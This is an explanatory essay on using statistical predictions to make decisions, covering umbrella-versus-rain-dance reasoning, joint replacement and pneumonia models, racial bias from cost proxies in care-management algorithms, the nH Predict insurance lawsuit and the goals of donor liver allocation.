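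The appeal to unmeasured benefits is also dangerous, because it can excuse any bad judgement. A parole board with a dreadful record could always reply that it was weighing things the figures don't measure, and no figures could prove it wrong. For the Illinois officials who sold paroles, the unmeasured factor was money. A sum of 21 points had the advantage that anybody could check it, which the accuracy figures don't measure either. Recht says Burgess hoped his method would make parole fairer and less political.

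So a parole board that claims to be pursuing another goal should say what it is, preferably before anyone checks its record. If it says it wants to keep families together, researchers can check whether it releases parents more readily than other prisoners with the same risk, and whether their children benefit. But some considerations aren't about results. A prisoner may be owed a chance to speak at a parole hearing even if nothing said there improves the forecast. And even when researchers can measure a benefit, people may disagree about how much weight to give it against others.

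Formulas have drawbacks that don't show up when their accuracy is compared with that of experts. Recht argues that staff who defer to their software lose expertise, and that following rules all day makes people complacent. The loss of expertise could eventually make the formulas' results worse too. Wittman's scale needed psychiatrists who could rate a patient's character, and a hospital that let such skills decay would have worse data to put into its formula.

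### Where mathematical methods work

Recht develops the argument in his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026), whose thesis is that mathematical methods have a "sweet spot". Henry Farrell's review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, explains that the methods work best on problems that are too messy to solve exactly but regular enough to predict, with clear outcomes, good data and comparable past cases. Chip design is one of the book's success stories. Engineers simplified the layout of a chip until a computer could search for good arrangements, which they could do because a chip is a sealed object that they control completely. Planners don't have that control over a city or a health service, because the people in it don't behave as a model prescribes.

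Farrell, a friend of Recht's, argues that a contest between people and machines needs a task with clear outcomes and good data, which is also the kind of task that machines do well. Even many wins by machines are therefore weak evidence of how they would do at tasks that can't be turned into contests.

The thesis is sensible, but it gives limited help to somebody deciding whether to use a formula. Farrell concedes that there is no satisfactory way to tell whether machine learning will work on a problem without building something and trying it. Trial and error is easier to accept when the problem involves chips than when it involves prisoners. The range of problems that machine learning can handle also changes over time. Engineers have made self-driving cars far more practical, although nobody has defined a good driver in statistical terms. Language models can now process a patient's written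 notes, so "machine-readable" covers much more than it did in Meehl's day. This gives a formula more facts to predict from, but someone still has to decide which outcome it should predict.

A clear objective isn't always enough. Programmers who write compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, know they want correct programs that run fast and use little memory and power. They can measure all of this, but they still rely mostly on rules of thumb because a full search for the best translation would take too long. The book's subtitle, *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*, is also open to criticism, because many of the failures the book describes, such as school closures during the Covid pandemic and certain cancer screening practices, are policy failures that could have happened without computers. The book deals only briefly with research on the algorithms that courts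 use, where a score can help to keep someone in jail.

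## When is a prediction enough to choose an action?

Some decisions need only a forecast of what will happen, but others need an estimate of what an action would change. If Burgess's parole table had forecast every violation correctly, the board could have used it to decide whom to release, but not whom to help with a job or a place to live, because the board can't tell from a man's chance of offending again how much a job would lower it.

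### The umbrella and the rain dance

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two decisions about rain. One person sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, which depends on the chance of rain. Another faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. That decision depends on whether dancing causes rain, which even an excellent weather forecast can't show.

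In their notation, X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome (here, rain) and π is the payoff, which depends on both. Doing slightly more of the action changes the payoff by

> dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's value if it doesn't change the outcome. An umbrella is valuable in rain but a burden in sun, so computing this term requires a prediction of Y. The product after the plus sign is the payoff from changing the outcome, and computing it requires the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀. That effect is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, so only the prediction matters. A rain dance has no value in itself, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the decision depends only on the causal effect.

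To use the formula, a decision-maker must already know the payoffs. If staying dry in the rain is worth five times the bother of carrying an umbrella, it is worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Most people can estimate these values for an umbrella, but estimating them for an operation is much harder.

Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions of the umbrella kind "prediction policy problems". They think such problems are common and that economists, who mostly study causes, have neglected them. They also think machine learning suits these problems better than ordinary regression. Regression tries to estimate each factor's influence without bias, even when there are too few data to estimate it precisely. If it estimates one factor's weight as 4, give or take 10, a forecaster will usually predict better by shrinking that weight towards zero. Shrinking biases the estimate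 of the factor's influence, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether it will rain.

### Hip and knee replacements

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is joint replacement, usually of a hip or knee. About 500,000 people a year have the operation on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It costs roughly $15,000 and recovery takes months, while the benefits accumulate over the rest of the patient's life. The researchers therefore call the operation futile for patients who die soon afterwards, and ask whether a model could identify them beforehand.

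The study used a 20% sample of Medicare beneficiaries, 7.4 million people, of whom 98,090 had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Of these, 1.4% died within a month and 4.2% died in the following eleven months. The target variable was death in those eleven months. The study excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them, which would have brought a causal effect back into the problem. The model used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims. It was fitted to two thirds of the patients and tested on the rest.

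They then simulated giving the riskiest patients' operations to people who qualified for a replacement but hadn't had one, and whose predicted risk was about average for that group. The table scales the results up to all of Medicare. Its last column follows from the death rates.

| Patients replaced | Share who died in months 1–12 | Futile operations averted | Money redirected per year | Survivors for each death |
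| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million | 1.3 |
| Riskiest 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million | 1.8 |
| Riskiest 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million | 3.1 |
| Riskiest 30% | 13.6% | 16,151 | $242 million | 6.4 |

(The paper's text puts the death rate of the riskiest 1% at 56%, but only the 43.5% in its table fits its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.)

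Kleinberg and colleagues highlight the 10% row. Avoiding 10,512 futile operations would free $158 million a year for people who would benefit, but would also mean postponing surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died.

In an appendix to *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), a broader critique of making decisions about people by predicting their futures, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object that the model predicts who will die, not who will benefit. A patient can survive the year with severe complications, and people recover at different speeds, yet the study uses the same break-even point for everyone. Patients also differ in how much they value pain relief and which risks they will accept, and the insurance claims used to build the model don't record these preferences. Most of the people turned away would have lived. Wang and colleagues divide 38,533 by 10,512 and conclude that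 about four people would lose an operation through a wrong prediction for every futile operation averted. The death rate in the table implies a ratio nearer three, because the 10,512 excludes cases where the replacement patient would have died too.

Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about benefit and checked whether the riskiest patients had seen doctors more often for joint pain, or had more physiotherapy or joint injections. They found no significant difference. This is some evidence that these patients didn't need the operation more than others, but it doesn't show how much any of them gained from it.

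The critics are more convincing if the proposal is a rule for refusing surgery. An umbrella keeps everyone equally dry, but a new hip gives one patient ten good years and another a long infection. A patient with a 24% chance of dying within the year has a 76% chance of living to use the new joint, and may reasonably want the operation. The case for the model is stronger for patients with the highest predicted risk, and Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the aim is only to reallocate the riskiest 1% of operations.

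*Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* (2026) reports a model of one-year mortality. In about 76% of pairs made up of a patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Besides age, its warning signs include anaemia, poor kidney function and low levels of albumin, a protein in the blood. The paper treats these as markers of limited reserve rather than firm reasons to refuse surgery, and recommends improving the patient's condition before operating. A high predicted risk then leads a surgeon to consider this third option, besides operating right away or not operating.

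### Risk and treatment effect

Hospitals often give scarce help to the people at highest risk. Suppose a clinic has one place on a programme that prevents heart attacks, and two patients who could take it.

| | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

A model that predicts heart attack risk perfectly will rank patient A first, because A's risk is highest. But treating a hundred patients like B prevents ten heart attacks, compared with two for a hundred patients like A. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the predicted risks are already correct.

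Ranking by risk works if the treatment removes the same share of everybody's risk. If the programme cut every patient's risk by a quarter, A's risk would fall by ten percentage points and B's by five, so A should have the place. A threshold like the one NICE sets for statins makes sense on roughly this assumption. The assumption may be nearly true for a drug that acts on everyone in the same way, but it is causal, so data on who falls ill cannot confirm it.

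Researchers have compared two ways of choosing whom to treat for high blood pressure. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) describes the SPRINT trial, which randomly assigned patients to intensive or standard treatment and found that intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25%. Doctors have usually aimed such treatment at people whose systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, is 130 or more. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) instead estimated each person's benefit. They combined SPRINT with a second trial and used a causal forest, a method that searches for groups in which treated and untreated patients had especially different outcomes (*Machine learning in hypertension*, 2023). They reported that treating people with a positive estimated benefit prevented more cardiovascular disease per person treated than treating everyone at 130 or more.

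This kind of result needs care because a search through many groups will find some that responded well by chance. The original SPRINT analysis found no significant differences in effect between demographic groups, but a later analysis found that the effect among Black participants varied with whether they lived alone. A rule based on such findings has to be confirmed in new patients.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) followed patients in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, whom care teams had chosen to contact based on either predicted risk or predicted benefit. The patients chosen by benefit made meaningfully fewer visits for acute care, such as emergency treatment. The teams reached and engaged similar shares of both groups, so the difference wasn't because one group was easier to engage. The risk list tended to have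 people with several long-standing illnesses who already used hospitals heavily. The benefit list had more people at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis or an insurer's refusal to pay, when a phone call might still change what happened next. The study compared cohorts, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it measured what happened to patients under each policy instead of estimating it from old data.

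The same pattern appears outside medicine. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. When an office had places for only some of the people with a given score, it chose among them at random. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of the services at different levels of risk, and they found that people with moderate scores gained most.

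Liu and colleagues study supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, in which the court releases a defendant before trial on condition of electronic monitoring. Official guidance recommended supervision for defendants whose predicted risk was above a threshold. Monitoring seemed to prevent slightly more missed court dates among riskier defendants, but its estimated effect was also larger on average for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones. Ranking defendants by risk therefore prevented fewer missed court dates than was possible. These estimates are too rough to settle a policy, but they show that officials who want to monitor the riskiest people, whether or not monitoring works best on them, can't appeal to efficiency alone and need a moral argument.

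There are arguments for ranking patients by risk rather than by expected benefit. Many people think a hospital should help the sickest first even if others would gain more, and a list ordered by need is easier to explain to the public. Risk is also much easier to estimate than a treatment effect. But a hospital that ranks by risk for these reasons should say that it has chosen to put need above total benefit.

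### Why asthma seemed to protect people

So far, "risk" has meant what would happen to someone without the treatment. Most models instead predict what happens to people under usual care, because their training data come from patients whom doctors were already treating.

The best-known example began in the 1990s, when Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients.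 The predicted outcome in the pneumonia study was death, although some later accounts say it was readmission to hospital, perhaps because the 2015 paper has a second case study on that subject.

The rule's forecast was correct as long as hospitals kept sending these patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have removed the treatment that made the forecast correct. The admission decision depends on how likely a patient is to die at home, but the records contained very few patients with asthma whom doctors had sent home.

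The most accurate method in the original project was a neural network. The researchers decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues built a model almost as accurate whose parts a doctor can inspect one at a time. It also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the pattern and remove it. This works when a doctor recognises a pattern as absurd, but it helps less when a pattern produced by past treatment looks plausible.

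### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions can affect the records people later use to judge the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. Suppose, for example, that a hospital treats 100 people with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given all of them radiotherapy.

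| | Two-year survival with radiotherapy | Two-year survival without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 10% |

A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict 70% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The hospital decides to spare patients a gruelling treatment when their predicted survival is below 50%, so it stops giving radiotherapy to people with fast tumours, who benefited from it most. Their survival falls to 10%, and the total number of survivors falls from 110 to 80.

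Suppose somebody measures how well the model distinguishes survivors from patients who died, counting ties as half. The figure rises from 65% before the change to 81% afterwards, because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. The model looks better even though thirty more people have died.

A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model predicted 40% survival for people with fast tumours and only 10% survived. But a common response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 10%, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and tests of accuracy would no longer reveal the problem.

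Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for their decisions. If 40% of a group survived before and 40% survive now, acting on the forecast has made no difference to the group's survival. If a model helps doctors save lives, more patients should survive than it predicted. The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with a yes-or-no feature, a threshold rule and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. They show that accuracy after deployment can't establish that a model is safe, but they don't show how often such harm occurs in practice.

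### Should training reflect the cost of errors?

Reading an X-ray for pneumonia is closer to the umbrella problem, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the doctor decides. Suppose missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this into the loss function, so that errors on people with pneumonia count 99 times as much during training, but this can backfire even in this kind of problem. The alternative is to train the model with an ordinary loss function and apply the weights afterwards. By the formula a/(a + b), a doctor should then act whenever the predicted chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

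In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays to compare training a model on a weighted loss with training it without weights and applying them afterwards. They scored both approaches by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the model trained on it. The model trained without weights did better in all five runs and at every stage of training. Applying the weights afterwards also did better in a second experiment, on a standard set of labelled images.

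Their explanation is that a loss function does two jobs. It determines which answer the model should give when it is uncertain, and it also determines how much the model gains during training by becoming less uncertain. Weighting does the first job correctly and can spoil the second. If q is the true chance of pneumonia given the X-ray, the prediction that minimises a weighted logarithmic loss, a standard choice for this kind of model, is

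> p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The best weighted prediction is about 92% for a patient whose true chance is 10%, and 99% for one whose true chance is 50%. The weights push most patients' predictions into a narrow band near 100%, so training rewards the model less for learning to tell those patients apart.

Training should sometimes take the decision into account. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mo Liu, 2026) gives an example with two roads, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The better road changes at about 1 on this scale. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the change at 4, so it sends many drivers down the worse road. A line that fits much worse overall puts the change in the right place. This happens because the true relationship is curved, and the best-fitting line is inaccurate near the point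 where the decision changes. Liu explains that training on the quality of decisions can help when a model is too simple for the data. It tends to learn more slowly when the model can represent the true pattern, because many different predictions lead to the same decision and the training doesn't distinguish between them. Large neural networks are rarely too simple in this sense, so for them it seems sensible to try ordinary training first and account for how serious each kind of error is afterwards. A hospital can check which approach works better by testing both on patients whose outcomes it already knows.

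### What the remedies need

The causal problems are harder to fix, because a hospital never sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu et al., 2024), a later paper that Kleinberg co-wrote, examines when a prediction alone is enough to choose an action. It concludes that there must be an action that improves the outcome for everyone concerned, whatever their circumstances. Carrying an umbrella when it rains meets that condition, but radiotherapy, job training and electronic monitoring may not help everyone who receives them.

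Where the condition fails, Liu and colleagues recommend estimating a person's outcome under each possible action. A hospital can build one model of the outcome with treatment and another of the outcome without it, then treat the people for whom the difference is large enough. If places are limited, it should give them to the people with the largest differences. A pneumonia model built this way would predict death at home and death in hospital separately, so the survival of asthma patients treated in intensive care couldn't make asthma look harmless.

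These models need more than a record of patients and outcomes. The data must show which treatment each person received. They must also include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors treated the patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the treatment will seem worse than it is. One person's treatment mustn't change another's outcome, which is doubtful when patients compete for beds. And among people with the same recorded facts, some must have had the treatment and some not:

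> 0 < P(treated | X = x) < 1 for every x

The pneumonia records would not have met this last condition if every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care. No statistical method could then have used those records to estimate what happens to such patients at home. A trial could in principle provide the answer, but no ethics committee would allow doctors to send these patients home for one, so the hospital would have to rely on medical knowledge.

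A randomised trial is the most reliable source of evidence where it is ethical, because chance alone decides who is treated. Where a trial isn't possible, researchers can compare people just above and just below a threshold, who are nearly alike except that only one group received the treatment. This gives a credible estimate for people near the threshold but reveals little about those far from it. Institutions can also create useful data cheaply, as the unemployment offices did. For example, if a hospital has three places left in a programme and ten patients with the same score, it can draw lots and follow all ten to begin to learn whether the programme works for patients with that score.

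## Can cost or diagnosis stand in for a patient's need?

A hospital that decides to help its sickest patients first has to identify them, usually from bills, diagnoses and doctors' notes. These records depend on how sick a patient is, but also on whether the patient saw a doctor and what the doctor did.

### Scoring patients by what they will cost

The best-known evidence on cost comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). The researchers studied a commercial algorithm in use at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can usually see only such a product's output, but these researchers also had its input data, its objective and the patients' later health records. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

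The hospital used the algorithm to help choose patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. Such programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Each year the algorithm scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred anyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

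Health systems usually assume that the patients in greatest need will gain most from such a programme. The manufacturer measured need by each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

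The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The algorithm didn't use race, yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the algorithm against cost, which it was built to predict, would therefore have revealed little wrong with it.

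The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more of the preventive care they were offered when their doctor was also Black.

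To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the decision for most candidates, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among people with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

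### Why a perfect forecast of cost can misrank need

An invented example with four patients and two places shows how this happens. Ann works shifts and lives far from the clinic, so she gets little treatment for each of her illnesses. Dan also gets little treatment for each of his, while Bob and Cara see specialists whenever they need to.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Spending per illness | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
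| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 6 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Bob | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cara | 3 | $3,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Dan | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The model predicts cost without error, but it gives the places to Bob and Cara when Ann is the sickest of the four. Cost is of some use, because it rightly puts Dan last, but more data or a better algorithm could not move Ann up the list.

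Suppose a patient with H illnesses costs the health system C = sH, where s is the spending per illness. Patients with the same predicted cost R then have R/s illnesses, so those with a lower s are sicker at the same score. If s is lower on average for one group, a model that predicts cost correctly will understate that group's illness, whether or not group membership is one of its inputs.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer later argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The usual checks compare predictions with the target variable, and here the fault is in the target variable.

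### A diagnosis requires a visit to the doctor

Diagnoses look like a better measure of illness than bills do, but they have a similar weakness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used records of 177,825 emergency visits to predict which patients would soon have a stroke. Some of the predictors were familiar, such as an earlier stroke or heart disease. Others were strange, including accidental injuries, abnormal breast findings, screening for colon cancer and sinusitis. (The results for colon screening and sinusitis were not statistically significant.)

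The stroke data consisted of billing codes and doctors' notes, so a stroke was recorded only if the patient noticed symptoms and went to hospital, and a doctor there ordered the right test and recognised the result. People who turn up for colon screening or see a doctor about their sinuses are more likely to have a stroke recorded, which explains how screening can predict stroke without causing it. The model was therefore partly predicting who uses health care. A hospital that used it to decide whom to test for stroke would direct still more tests to the people who already get them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that the model's inputs have the same flaw as its outcome, because a patient's recorded medical history also depends on past visits.

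*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) estimates how many strokes doctors in Florida missed at first, using evidence that often comes to light later. Doctors missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. If 10% of patients in each group had a stroke, the initial diagnoses would show strokes in 7.2% of Black patients and 8.4% of the others. A model trained on those diagnoses would rank Black patients as lower risk, although both groups had the same risk.

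### The inversion problem

Costs and diagnoses both record what people did. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider class of cases in which a model predicts behaviour but its users care about a state of mind behind it, such as what someone wants or would judge on reflection. The paper imagines a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner loves Doritos but buys small bags to limit how much they eat. Because the bags run out quickly, the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating more than they want to.

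They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long an echo takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing how sound travels in water. Recording more echo times does not replace that knowledge. Similarly, inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, which is called "inversion", requires some psychology.

Their strongest evidence comes from social media. An audit of Facebook found that its news feed, which learns from quick and often thoughtless clicks, ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even though users said they valued both equally. The feature that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, showed no such pattern.

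The main medical example is a model that reads X-rays. Developers usually train it on what radiologists wrote, but the hospital wants to know what a good radiologist would conclude after careful thought. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet the training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working. Even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's opinion. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, which showed that clinicians were more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and poorer patients. A model trained on those clinicians' judgements would learn to overlook these problems too.

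They admit that, apart from the knee study, they have little direct evidence of harm from automating experts' judgements. The danger also depends on the kind of error experts make. Suppose tired radiologists miss one in ten clear cases of pneumonia at random. A model trained on their reports will give such X-rays a 90% chance of pneumonia, which is above any sensible threshold for flagging the disease, so the model can be more reliable than the radiologists it learned from. But it can't learn to detect a sign that most radiologists always miss, or one they miss mainly in certain patients.

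A partial remedy is to collect better judgements for a small sample and use them to interpret the larger data set. A social media company can survey some of its users about which posts they were glad to see. A hospital could ask several rested radiologists to reread a sample of X-rays and learn where the routine reports go wrong. Adding a second objective would not provide this information. A route planner can balance time against fuel because it has figures for both, but a hospital's data set has no figure for patients' need.

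### Changing the target variable

An optimistic reading is that a better target variable repairs the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores on each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of its top 3% |
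| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and the new group still accounted for a large part of the spending. The Black share was well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, which used the actual illnesses that a working model has to predict.

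The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers concluded that such biases "are fixable", and the repair required no special fairness technique.

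It is less clear how widely organisations have adopted the repair. The study didn't name the product, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings. The researchers offered other organisations free help with their algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, the newsletter of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, searched 11,500 citations and found only 58 articles that met its criteria, which is little evidence for tools that score so many people.

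The case for optimism about proxies is strongest when they stand in for a physical event that leaves traces. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model of heart attack risk in emergency patients and checked it against the patients' later health outcomes rather than doctors' opinions. They found that doctors tested many people who were very unlikely to be having a heart attack and failed to test others at high risk. Obermeyer (2023), in slides for the talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, treats test results as a good but imperfect proxy for a blocked artery. Unlimited money could improve that proxy, because whether the artery is blocked is a matter of fact.

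People have to decide what "need for care" means before anyone can measure it. A count of chronic conditions gives heart failure and a mild thyroid problem one point each. To weight conditions by severity, someone would have to decide how many points depression should get compared with diabetes. The count also relies on diagnoses, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, which suggests that even the corrected model may understate their illness.

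Avoidable costs are also a good candidate for measuring need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If need means the risk of a crisis that a nurse could prevent, emergency visits and hospital stays may measure it better than a list of conditions.

The hospital can't use accuracy to choose between these definitions, because each model in the table does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. This is a small example of Recht's metrical determinism. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for and then choose the outcome that fits. Officials face the same sort of choice when they use re-arrest as a proxy for crime, or survival as a proxy for the benefit of a transplant.

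### How long should an insurer pay for nursing care?

The hospital and its patients wanted roughly the same thing from the care-management programme, but an insurer that decides how long to pay for a nursing home has interests that partly conflict with the patient's. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare. These insurers receive a fixed monthly payment for each member and pay for nursing care out of it. This gives them a financial reason to avoid paying for days of care the patient doesn't need, but also to stop paying while the patient still needs care.

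In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, the company behind the nH Predict tool, in a federal court in Minnesota. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs allege the insurer relied on nH Predict although it had stated in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs also allege that the tool overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors.

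UnitedHealth Group denies this, along with nearly every other allegation and any liability, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The company accepts that Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a broken leg and ankle, that he was having physical therapy in early July, and that the insurer did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage.

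The court has dismissed most of the claims, but in February 2025 it let those for breach of contract continue (Clough, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, 2025). In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors (Law360 case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). That summer the company asked to add a new defence. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026), but a magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September. The plaintiffs had until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). By early September the court had not certified the case as a class action, and nobody had yet proved in court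 how the insurer used the tool.

Whatever the court finds, a forecast of length of stay is a poor measure of how long a patient needs to stay. Suppose half the people with a certain fracture can safely go home after 15 days and the other half after 25. The single forecast that minimises squared error is 20 days. A nursing home can use that figure to plan its beds, but an insurer that stops paying on day 20 leaves half of these patients without cover for the last five days they need. If they then leave because they can't afford to stay, the forecast becomes self-fulfilling, like the one in the radiotherapy example. Past stays, like past costs, are also a flawed measure of need because they partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for.

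Insurers can reply that shorter stays are often better for patients. National Affairs' *Life Support* reprints the abstract of a 2017 study by Huckfeldt and colleagues, which compared Medicare Advantage patients with people on traditional Medicare after joint replacement, stroke or heart failure. The Medicare Advantage patients received less intensive care after leaving hospital and, according to the study's title, had better outcomes. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but people who chose Medicare Advantage may have been healthier in ways the records don't show. The study gives a reason not to treat every shortened stay as a harm, but it isn't about nH Predict or patients whose doctors thought they should stay longer.

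An insurer confident that its predicted dates match patients' needs could test this on those patients. It would first have to say what the nursing care is meant to achieve, such as patients being able to climb the stairs at home. It would then have to report how many could do so when it stopped paying, and how many were back in hospital a month later.

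## What should a formula for allocating donor organs maximise?

Registries record deaths more reliably than hospitals record need, so survival looks like a safer target than cost or diagnosis. Since March 2018 the UK has used predicted survival to decide who gets many of its donor livers. Critics say the formula predicts survival badly for some patients, and some also doubt that it should maximise survival over the next few years. People often make both criticisms at once, but better predictions would address only the first.

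### Need, utility and benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donor organs in the UK, reviewed its liver scheme in 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and their families to take part and described three goals that the planners had considered.

- Need puts the sickest patients first. Fewer people die waiting, but the sickest may not live as long after the operation.
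- Utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it. This favours patients who are less ill, so more of the sickest die on the list.
- Benefit gives it to whoever will gain the most extra life from it.

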